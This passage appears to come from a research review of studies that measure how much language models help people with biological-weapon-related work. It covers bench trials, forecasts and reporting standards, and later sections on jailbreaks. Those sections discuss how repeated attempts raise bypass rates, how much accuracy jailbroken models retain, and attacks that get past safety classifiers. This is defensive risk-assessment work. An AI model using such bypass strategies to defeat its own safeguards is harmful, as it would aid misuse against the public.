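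The *p*-values are one-sided, so 0.759 means chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about three times in four.

The gain was clearest in cell culture, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger, at 79.7% against 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because excluding dropouts can unbalance groups that random assignment had made similar.

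People with models also completed cell culture about six days earlier on average (95% confidence interval one to eleven days), and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. The models therefore probably helped with this task. The gain was about the same as that associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning, so it was useful but did not transform what people could do.

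### What the pooled model does

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the main comparison provided little information about moderate effects. After the trial, the team therefore built a statistical model that combined the results from all five tasks.

Each of the 153 participants has a success or a failure recorded for each of the five tasks. The statistical model estimates how skilled each person was, how hard each task was and how much access to language models changed the odds of success on it. It assumes that the effects of access on the five tasks are related, so it pulls each estimated effect towards their average, more strongly for tasks with little data. A few lucky successes on one hard task therefore count for less, and data from an easier task such as cell culture help to estimate the effect on the others.

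The team used this model to estimate a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind. At that ratio, if 12% of novices could complete a task unaided, about 17% would complete it with a language model. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The team estimated an 85.5% probability that language models help at all on such a task.

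For the full core sequence, the statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, even though participants with language models finished slightly less often. The ratios for the individual tasks explain the difference. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could begin virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the sequence. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, the ratio for the sequence would be the product of their ratios, 0.85 and 1.54, which is about 1.3.

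Among the people who produced the virus, four of the 14 with language models also completed the cloning, compared with five of the nine without. With numbers this small, the difference may well be luck, and the pooled statistical model largely treats it as chance.

The pooled estimate uses much more data than the main comparison and is probably a better guess at the size of the effect. But it is weaker evidence than an equally precise preregistered result, because the team chose this analysis after learning how few people had finished. Researchers who choose a method late can settle on one that happens to give an interesting answer, even without meaning to, and preregistering the measure rules that out.

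The team reduced this risk by fitting four versions of the model and choosing the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. All four gave similar overall estimates, so the result does not depend much on that choice. It depends more on the assumption that the effect on other tasks would be similar to the effect on these five. Five tasks are a small sample, and the estimate for a "typical" task applies only to tasks like these.

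### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

The team also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site gives the count as 16 out of 17 in its own summary, which seems to divide the tasks differently.)

The count is weaker evidence than it looks because the results are not independent. The same people attempted every task, as in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4. Results for the steps within a task are even less independent, because anyone who reached the fifth step had also passed the first four.

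The result also depends on which steps are counted. Before the trial, the team registered an intermediate milestone for each task. Ten people in each group reached the milestone for virus production. The 22 steps include an easier version of that milestone, on which people with models did better.

A statistical analysis of how far each person got is more informative than the count. It put the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with models were also more likely to start tasks. That could matter outside a trial, where novices aren't expected to attend 39 sessions and many would never start.

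### Why the models did not help more

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. They could usually get step-by-step instructions for a procedure such as cell culture. Cloning was harder because it also required analysing DNA sequences and choosing suitable pieces and reagents, which the models often got wrong. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet-only group, but the two groups asked for the correct ones at a similar rate.

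The team suggests that novices also had trouble asking the models good questions. Experts write most biology tests for language models in precise technical terms, but a beginner may not know which terms to use, which details to include or when an answer is wrong. Around 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault.

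This explanation is plausible, but the trial gives it only limited support. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and neither were those who uploaded more images. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and participants whose cells kept dying may have used the models more because they had more questions.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Some skills, such as handling cells without contaminating them or judging whether they look healthy, are easier to learn by watching. The ranking understates the models' combined value, though. Participants with model access could choose among several models, so they may have split their votes. They also used models more often than any single website.

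Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the task alone does not explain why participants with access lost confidence in the models.

### Wrong advice and hands-on skill

The trial revived the argument about tacit knowledge. Some took the result as confirmation that a chatbot cannot teach laboratory skill, while others replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, looked for evidence in the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any work by hand. A computer can solve that problem, so a good model should have been able to help.

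In the original figures, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and the trial's records counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, so it looked as if most had known what to do but failed at the bench.

But many of the "correct" requests had included several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the right pieces but the wrong method of joining them. That left 29 people who could have succeeded.

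| People with models | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a choice of materials and method that could work | 56 (materials only) | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

The recount weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main obstacle in this task, because more people failed before the bench work than originally counted. Hands-on skill was still an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice failed.

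Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that 41% is also an upper estimate. People who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and so better at the bench as well. If everyone with a model who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That would be 32% of the group, compared with the 18% who succeeded with only the internet. With better advice, the group with models might therefore have done substantially better than the internet-only group instead of slightly worse.

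These counts cover only the people with models. Measuring how much the models' mistakes reduced uplift would require the same recount for the internet-only group, whose members chose the pieces without a model and may have made just as many mistakes.

Results from the other tasks also give some reason to doubt that hands-on skill decides everything. More than half of the internet-only group completed cell culture without a teacher, although experts had expected it to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Far fewer people completed cloning, which involved more analysis. The comparison is rough, because each task had its own standard and deadline, but it suggests that a patient beginner can pick up some tacit skills from videos and repeated attempts.

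Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that set participants back the most, and that they handle badly written questions better. They conclude that future trials with newer models could find more uplift. It is reasonable to expect better advice from these models, but testing their answers cannot show whether novices would follow the advice or succeed at the manual work afterwards. One of the analysts, Nelly Mak, had co-written SecureBio's earlier essay arguing that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than critics assume. The forecast of more uplift fits that view, though the notebook counts do not depend on it.

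### What forecasters had expected

By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written tests. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The Scale AI and SecureBio study later found that models more than tripled novices' scores on such questions. Many people expected novices to see a similar gain in laboratory work.

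In a survey connected with the trial, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) estimated how many participants would complete the core sequence.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' estimate | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how often people with models would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for that group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, far below the 27% they predicted. They may have been roughly right about the internet-only group, whose interval runs from about 3% to 14%.

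The forecasts implied an uplift of 15 percentage points. The trial is strong evidence against a difference that large, because its interval for the difference ends at about 7 points. Expressed as a ratio, the forecast uplift was 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result therefore shows that models did not make a large share of novices capable of the full sequence, but it is much weaker evidence against models having doubled a small chance of success.

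How much this should lower estimates of risk depends on the threat. The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 if the worry is that almost any student could do the work with a chatbot. The ratio matters more for the risk that a rare, persistent person might succeed, and the trial leaves it very uncertain.

Even the success rates are hard to apply to a real project. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants attempt some tasks in parallel. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, then carry the result of each stage into the next. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, use a model outside fixed sessions and ask other people for help. The team warns against using its results as a worst-case estimate.

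### Righetti's lessons

In a February 2026 post, Luca Righetti of METR, one of the trial's two senior researchers, wrote that the result was very informative because it surprised most of the forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial also measured what novices can do unaided, which people had disagreed about. He argued that this baseline would help policymakers interpret a later trial that found, for example, a gain of 15 points.

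Righetti's main practical concern is that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a bench trial can take many weeks to run. Four new frontier models came out during this trial. He therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker written tests that companies run before each release are a good guide.

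He limits the proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse. If a trial shows that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, its developer can add them. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the evidence would have to come before its release.

The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, $2.9 million. These figures make the trial look slightly better value than it is, because researchers can rerun a written test on each new model for much less. Righetti replies that models now beat most such tests within months, after which the tests can no longer help rule out danger. He thinks a shortage of skilled people, especially for running operations, is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people had to work on this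 trial for more than a year.

Righetti also warns that a trial may underestimate a model. The result depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it, and both can improve after the trial ends. People may learn to ask better questions, and other companies may build tools that make the model more useful. He therefore advises developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Classifiers probably took months to develop, and using them early gives a company time to stop them from blocking legitimate science.

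Active Site says it plans to repeat and refine the trial. There appears to be no published bench trial of novices using 2026 models, or of trained biologists doing comparable work with and without a model. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This finding fits the Active Site result, but it concerns ordinary research and is weak evidence of how much a model could help a skilled team intent on harm.

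Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because such trials will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and there is no agreed standard of success for work on a new design. The research itself may also be dangerous, so it needs closer oversight than a trial with harmless materials and well-known methods.

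## Where the studies agree and where they differ

The main controlled studies, listed by year, compare work done with a language model to work done with only the internet.

| Year | Study | Models | Safeguards | Participants | Work scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | RAND | Two unnamed models from 2023 | On, jailbreaking allowed | 12 teams of three researchers | Attack plans | 0.22 points lower with a model on a nine-point scale, not significant |
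| 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Off for experts, on for students | 50 biologists, 50 students | Answers to set tasks | Gains of 0.88 points (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10, not significant after correction |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 | One group with, one without | Few details given | Answers to questions | "Minor uplift" without safeguards, none with them |
| 2024 | Meta | Llama 3 | Unclear | Teams of two | Chemical and biological attack plans | No significant uplift |
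| 2024 | Meta | Llama 3 405B | "Unmoderated", refusal training unclear | 31 novices, 31 experts | Phases of a practice break-in | 22% more phases for novices, 6% fewer for experts, neither significant |
| 2025 | Esvelt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No change described | 12 biologists | Predictions about a new threat | 28.5 points with the model, 43.5 without, not significant |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Off | 8 to 10 contractors per group | Plans to acquire a weapon | 63% with the model, 25% without |
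| 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | People with doctoral-level expertise | Virology protocols | 67% with the model, about 34% without |
| 2025 | Los Alamos | o1 | No change described | 10 novices | Bench work | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt with the model, 1 of 5 without |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Off | 33 people with doctorates | Written protocols | 64% with the model, 37% without |
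| 2026 | Scale AI and SecureBio | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | On | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding tasks | About 17% correct with models, 5% without |
| 2026 | Active Site | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and others | Classifiers off, refusal training probably on | 153 novices | Bench work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| 2026 | Amazon | One unnamed model | Not disclosed | 527 people with minimal training | Attack plans | "Material" uplift in one of four scenarios |

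The trials that scored whole attack plans agree that a typical plan fails, even with a model's help. None of the plans in RAND's trial reached the satisfactory range, every plan in the Claude Opus 4 trial contained a critical error, and Amazon's experts gave the average plan at most a 28% chance of delivering the weapon.

The studies also suggest that people leave much of a model's help unused. Novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study often scored below the models they consulted. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that Active Site's participants each exchanged anywhere from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words) with models over eight weeks.

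The studies disagree about how much the models helped. Differences in the models, the work, the participants or the safeguards might explain this.

### Newer models

Reported gains rise after 2024, probably in part because models improved. When Anthropic's graders used the same rubric for two models, scores with the model were 1.53 times those without it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4. But the large gains on plans and protocols all come from Anthropic, which also removed the safeguards and scored against detailed rubrics, so comparing its results with RAND's trial doesn't show how much of the difference is due to better models.

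The use of newer models also cannot explain the sharpest disagreement, which is between a study by Scale AI and SecureBio and one by Active Site. Both studies ran around the middle of 2025 and offered participants o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, and the odds of finishing the core tasks by about 0.78 in the Active Site study. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap this wide only about one time in 50.

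Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices in Scale AI and SecureBio's study scored far higher on that test with models than without. So models that did well on the test, and helped novices do well on it, still did not help more novices complete the laboratory work.

### Questions, plans and bench work

That contrast suggests that uplift depends on the kind of work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* separates knowledge-based uplift from what it calls "real uplift", which includes the skill to carry out an experiment. On this view, gains should be largest for answering questions, smaller for planning and smallest for laboratory work.

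The results from 2025 models fit that order if the measure is a ratio, but not if it is a difference.

| Work | Without a model | With a model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions (Scale AI and SecureBio) | About 5% | 17% to 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |
| Plans to acquire a weapon (Anthropic, Claude Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points |
| Cell culture (Active Site) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 points |
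| Core laboratory sequence (Active Site) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

(The figures for plans are average marks. The others are success rates.)

Models helped about as much with cell culture as with the questions, measured in percentage points. The ratio for cell culture is much smaller mainly because more than half the novices succeeded without a model, so their success rate could not have tripled. The difference was largest for plans.

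The core sequence is better evidence that bench work is different. Few people completed it unaided, so a large ratio was as possible as it was on the questions, but no gain appeared. The kind of work is therefore the best supported of the four explanations. No study has given the same people questions, a plan and bench work with the same model, which could have strengthened that support.

Plans are the hardest of the three to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports interviews with people who had run uplift studies, many of whom called planning on paper a highly dubious stand-in for a real route to harm. A good plan might still matter to someone who already has laboratory skills, but no study has followed a plan from paper into the laboratory.

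### Novices and experts

Novices may lack the skill to use a good answer, and experts may already know most of it. Both explanations are plausible, but the first predicts that experts gain more from access and the second that novices do, so one or the other would fit almost any result.

The results differ on whether novices or experts gain more from a model. In OpenAI's trial, biologists gained more than students, but only the biologists had a model that did not refuse. In Meta's hacking trial, novices improved and experts did slightly worse, but either change could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4 raised contractors' average scores by 38 points and experts' by about 23, but the two groups did different tasks.

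The two studies from mid-2025 do not fit well with the idea that novices cannot use good answers. The people who answered most of the questions in Scale AI and SecureBio's study knew less biology than many of Active Site's participants, but they gained more from access to a model.

Active Site also tested whether some participants benefited more than others in cell culture. It found no significant evidence that the benefit depended on earlier biology experience (*p* = 0.27), earlier use of language models (*p* = 0.12) or non-verbal reasoning (*p* = 0.90). Detecting a difference between subgroups takes far more people than detecting an overall effect, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

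"Novice" also means different things across the studies, which makes their results harder to compare. Amazon excluded complete beginners from most of its scenarios, while Scale AI and SecureBio identified novices by their self-reported backgrounds.

### Safeguards

Safeguards alone do not explain why the results differ. Anthropic found large gains without safeguards and RAND got a null result with them, but Scale AI and SecureBio's novices more than tripled their scores with safeguards on, and Active Site's novices gained little with the safety classifiers off.

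These exceptions may be due to the tasks, which were unlikely to trigger safeguards in either study. Safeguards could matter much more when someone openly asks for help with a weapon.

To measure what safeguards do, a study has to vary them while keeping the task and the participants the same. Anthropic did this with Claude 3 but published no scores, and OpenAI did it with GPT-4o but did not discuss the difference. The effect of safeguards on uplift is therefore mostly unknown. For six of the 13 studies in the first table, it is unclear which safeguards were on.

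### What the bench result rules out

The case for treating bench work as different rests heavily on Active Site's null result, so it matters how large an effect that trial could have missed. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without a model and p₂ is the rate with one. In the formula, 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If p₁ is 6.6% and p₂ is 20%, the formula gives 6.18 × (0.062 + 0.160) ÷ 0.018, or about 76 people per group.

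With 77 and 76 participants in its two groups, the trial had an 80% chance of a significant result only if models roughly tripled the success rate, to about 15 successes in the group with models instead of five. The exact test that the team used is slightly stricter and requires a success rate nearer 21% or 22% in that group.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* similarly reports 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%. The sample had seemed large enough because the team expected much higher success rates, at which about 75 people per group would have given 90% power.

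A result of "no significant difference" therefore does little by itself to rule out a real effect. If models had doubled the success rate, to about 13%, the test would have missed the increase at least 60% of the time. Even if they had tripled it, the test would have missed the increase about 20% of the time.

The actual counts rule out more than that phrase does. If 20% of novices could finish the sequence with a model, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes only about one time in 4,000. A 20% success rate with mid-2025 models is therefore very unlikely for people like these under these conditions.

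A doubling is harder to exclude because the unaided rate is also uncertain. If only 3% of novices could really finish without a model, a doubling would give 6%, close to the rate in the group with models. This is why the 95% interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power.

### What pushes the estimates up or down

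A larger sample reduces error from chance but not from other sources. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects advice on those other sources, for both uplift studies and tests of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on their own. The advice ranges from design to documentation and has three aims: internal validity (the model, and not something else, caused the difference), external validity (the result holds for other people and settings), and reproducibility (others could repeat the study).

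Paskov and colleagues list nine problems raised in their interviews and judge that standard trial methods are inadequate for five of them: choosing a comparison group, differences in participants' skill with AI, models that change during a study, AI use by the comparison group, and participants' expectations.

No participant was really planning an attack. Amazon gave its participants personas with a life history, motives and a path to radicalisation, but a persona does not make someone as persistent as a committed attacker. Low persistence probably lowers scores with and without a model, so it could raise or lower the measured uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends good hourly pay and bonuses for reaching milestones. Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses also give the comparison group a reason to cheat.

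The studies set different time limits. Meta's hackers had an hour with the model, and Active Site's novices had 156 hours in the laboratory. A short study overstates uplift if the model mainly saves time, and misses uplift if people need weeks to learn a skill from it. An attacker may have months, so results from a single day are a poor guide to how much the model would help them.

**Training.** Participants who know how to use a model should get more from it, and most of the practitioners interviewed for STREAM thought that a test of a model's maximum capabilities needs trained or experienced users. But training only the group with the model may also teach them something about the task. Active Site avoided this problem by training both groups, but its course lasted only four hours, so the trial may understate what a skilled user could do.

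**AI in ordinary web search.** The Scale AI and SecureBio study and the Active Site study both kept AI summaries away from the comparison group, but neither could remove web pages that a model wrote. Fewer people now use the internet without AI, so blocking it may make the measured uplift much larger than what a new model adds to the AI tools people already have.

Active Site also kept participants from asking anyone outside for help, even on online forums. This may have made the models look more useful than they would be to someone who could ask a knowledgeable friend.

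Developers ran eight of the 13 studies in the first table on their own models. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a small gain, yet the largest gain on plans came from Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4. Independent trials can have industry ties too. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up, helped fund the Active Site trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The team says funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run.

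For commercial or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Outsiders can't tell whether including those three would raise or lower the overall estimate.

### What developers leave out

Published studies also omit details that readers need. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an attack.

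Leaving details out of a study can lead to mistakes later. RAND withheld the names of its two models, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes the trial as a test of GPT-4. Readers who rely on that description might compare RAND's result directly with OpenAI's, although nobody outside RAND can confirm that the trials used the same model.

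*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for developers' reports that is meant to fix this. The first version covers only benchmarks, in which a model answers questions without a human user, though an appendix adds provisional advice for uplift studies. The advice is that researchers disclose how they designed the task, how they recruited and trained participants, which models and safeguards they used, and which effects the study was too small to detect.

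In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, fully described how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

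Individual tests were less fully documented than those totals suggest. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues had chosen three of the most detailed reports available, so other developers probably disclosed less. All three reviewers had helped write the checklist, but they showed each company their assessment and considered the company's objections.

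A test's answer format can affect whether a newer model appears to have improved. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test when asked to pick a single correct answer, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio required every correct answer and no wrong ones, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

Reed and colleagues left out uplift studies, so their scores do not measure how well developers report them. Applying the appendix to uplift studies would be harder, because details such as a grading rubric can themselves be dangerous. STREAM suggests that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body with the results.

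## What the trials imply about high attack success rates

A jailbreak that works 90% of the time gives its users roughly 90% of whatever help a model without safeguards could give them. The attack success rate does not show how much help that is. For that, it has to be combined with the results of uplift trials:

added successes = people who try × chance of getting past the safeguards × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

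A high attack success rate raises only the middle term. If the model adds nothing to what people can do with the internet alone, the last term is zero, and even a jailbreak that always works adds no successes.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for combining the two kinds of evidence. It describes a developer whose testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then enters that estimate into an "uplift model" to work out how much the safeguards discourage misuse.

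### A worked example from the bench trial

Active Site's trial can supply numbers for the last term. With only the internet, 6.6 in 100 novices completed the core laboratory tasks. The pooled analysis in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* put the risk ratio for those tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That ratio implies that 8.7 in 100 novices with a model would complete the tasks (6.6 × 1.32), which is 2.1 more novices per 100 than with only the internet.

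| Risk ratio | Added completions per 100 people, no safeguards | If 90% get past the safeguards | If 10% get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (lower bound) | −2.0 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.32 (estimate) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2.35 (upper bound) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 0.9 |

This is arithmetic, not an estimate of risk. The participants were volunteers doing harmless tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Active Site observed no gain in completion rates.

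Raising the bypass rate from 10% to 90% multiplies any gain by nine. But even with a bypass rate of exactly 90%, the effect could range from 1.8 fewer completions to 8.0 more. Measuring the attack success rate more precisely would not narrow that range, which comes from uncertainty about uplift.

The multiplication also relies on three simplifying assumptions. The first is that people who fail to get past the safeguards do as well as people who never had a model, although some of RAND's cells lost working time to refusals. The second is that people who succeed gain as much as the average participant, when they may be unusually skilled. The third is that the number of people who try is fixed. Gopal and colleagues argued that people's behaviour depends on how feasible something looks, so a helpful model might also lead more people to try.

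### Repeated attempts

The middle term is a rate per person, but many published success rates are per attempt, and someone whose request fails can try again. If each try independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 65% in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about 90% in 22. In the worked example, a rise from 10% to 65% increases the added completions from 0.2 to 1.4 per 100 people.

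Nguyen and colleagues tested whether repeating a harmful request is enough to get a model to comply. They sent 50 such requests to a small Llama 2 model in their original wording, without a jailbreak. Their language-model judge counted no successes when the model answered each request once, but at least one success on half of the requests when it answered each 100 times. The true figure may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and judging 100 replies per request gives the judge more chances to count a failure as a success by mistake. The experiment still shows that one refusal is poor evidence that a model will keep refusing.

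Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 10% could mean that every request has a one-in-ten chance, in which case ten tries raise the rate to 65%. It could also mean that one request in ten always works and the other nine never do, so repeated tries leave the rate at 10%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they ran Llama 2 models under many settings. The average success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the rate after 49 tries varied widely. Under some settings, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and a small chance on each try becomes a large one over many tries. The single-try average alone is therefore not enough to work out a persistent user's chances.

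The more sensitive answers a person needs, the more attempts they have to make. Suppose a project requires 20 such answers and each one takes a fresh series of independent attempts. At a 10% success rate per attempt, the user needs about 200 attempts on average, compared with about 22 at 90%. The extra attempts give the developer of a closed model, but not of an open-weight one, more chances to notice the user and block the account. A jailbreak that works on many different requests removes the need for most of the extra attempts, since the user has to find it only once.

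### Does a jailbroken model help as much as an unrestricted one?

Trials that switch the safeguards off measure what people can do with a model at its full ability. If a jailbreak makes the model's answers worse, those trials overstate the help that people who use the jailbreak would get.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the share of its original accuracy that a model loses after a jailbreak, which they call the jailbreak tax. Dangerous answers are hard to grade, so they made models refuse ordinary biology or mathematics questions with known answers, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were still right.

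Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. One Llama 3.1 model normally solved about 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak for that model cut its accuracy by 91%, which would leave it solving about 8%.

Jailbreaks that worked about equally often reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts, so the success rate did not predict the loss. In a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards, some jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attack can therefore succeed almost every time and still leave its user with a noticeably less accurate assistant.

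More recent results suggest that this protection is weakening. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of science questions. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between smaller and larger Llama models. The studies used different models and jailbreaks, which may explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might.

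The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across the models on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task, which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 had to work through by itself, the loss from a selection of the jailbreaks was 40%. Zhu and colleagues call the link with reasoning suggestive, because they had only five sets of questions. If the link holds, multiple-choice tests understate how much many jailbreaks would reduce a model's performance on a long project.

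The strongest attack the team tested reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with safety classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers. The set is small, but the result is a good reason to accept the team's advice that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

How much a trial without safeguards overstates the danger therefore depends on the model and the attacker. In the worked example, a 90% bypass rate added 1.9 completions per 100 people. If that gain shrank in proportion to the lost accuracy, it would fall to 1.8 with an accuracy loss of 7.7%, to 1.3 with 33.1%, and to less than 0.2 with 92%. The real reduction could be larger, because wrong answers can set people back, as Active Site's cloning task showed.

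For open-weight models the overstatement is probably small, because Nikolić and colleagues found that retraining a model to answer again largely preserved its accuracy.

### The case that the present risk is small

Some researchers conclude that jailbreaks matter little for now because measured uplift is small, even though bypass rates are high. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, gives the fullest version of this argument for biology. It found that no study comparing access to a model with access to the internet had shown a significant increase in what people could do.

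The review adds that gathering information is only an early stage of an attack. An attacker must also turn an idea into a live biological agent, test it and release it, and a chatbot cannot supply the laboratory, materials or practical skill this takes. It therefore recommends studying the whole chain from intention to harm. If a model makes one stage easier but nearly everyone still fails at the others, the last term of the relation stays small, and multiplying it by an attack success rate of 90% instead of 10% changes the product little.

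The number of people who try may be small too, since most people who could attempt a biological attack don't want to. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

Kapoor and colleagues make this argument in general terms. They say that to show marginal risk, an analysis should identify the threat, describe existing risks and defences, give evidence of what the model adds, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state its assumptions. They applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, including the Llama 2 exercise by Gopal and colleagues, and found six incomplete. They judged those studies insufficient to show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong.

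Amazon's trial offers some evidence that a model can give technical instruction without materially raising the ability to do harm. Nearly everyone who used the model got such instruction from it, but the team declared material uplift in only one of four scenarios. In April 2026, SFist, a San Francisco news site, summarised a New York Times investigation in which biosecurity experts described alarming answers from several chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar defence, replying that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks.

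The argument is strongest for the models the review covered. Its evidence comes from three trials that compared language models with the internet. All three tested models from 2023 and early 2024, and the same contractor took part in each. The trials by RAND and OpenAI could have missed moderate effects, and Anthropic gave too few details to judge its trial. The review concludes more cautiously than some people who cite it. It calls biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate threat, and says that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible.

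### The precautionary reply

Other researchers accept that some trials measured little uplift but object to treating uplift as fixed. Anthropic found a large gain on written plans in its trial of Claude Opus 4, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that held back Active Site's novices.

Trials also lag behind the models. When Active Site's null result appeared, the models it had tested were already an older generation. A developer, by contrast, can measure a bypass rate before release. On this view, the rate measures how much protection would fail if the next model were much more helpful.

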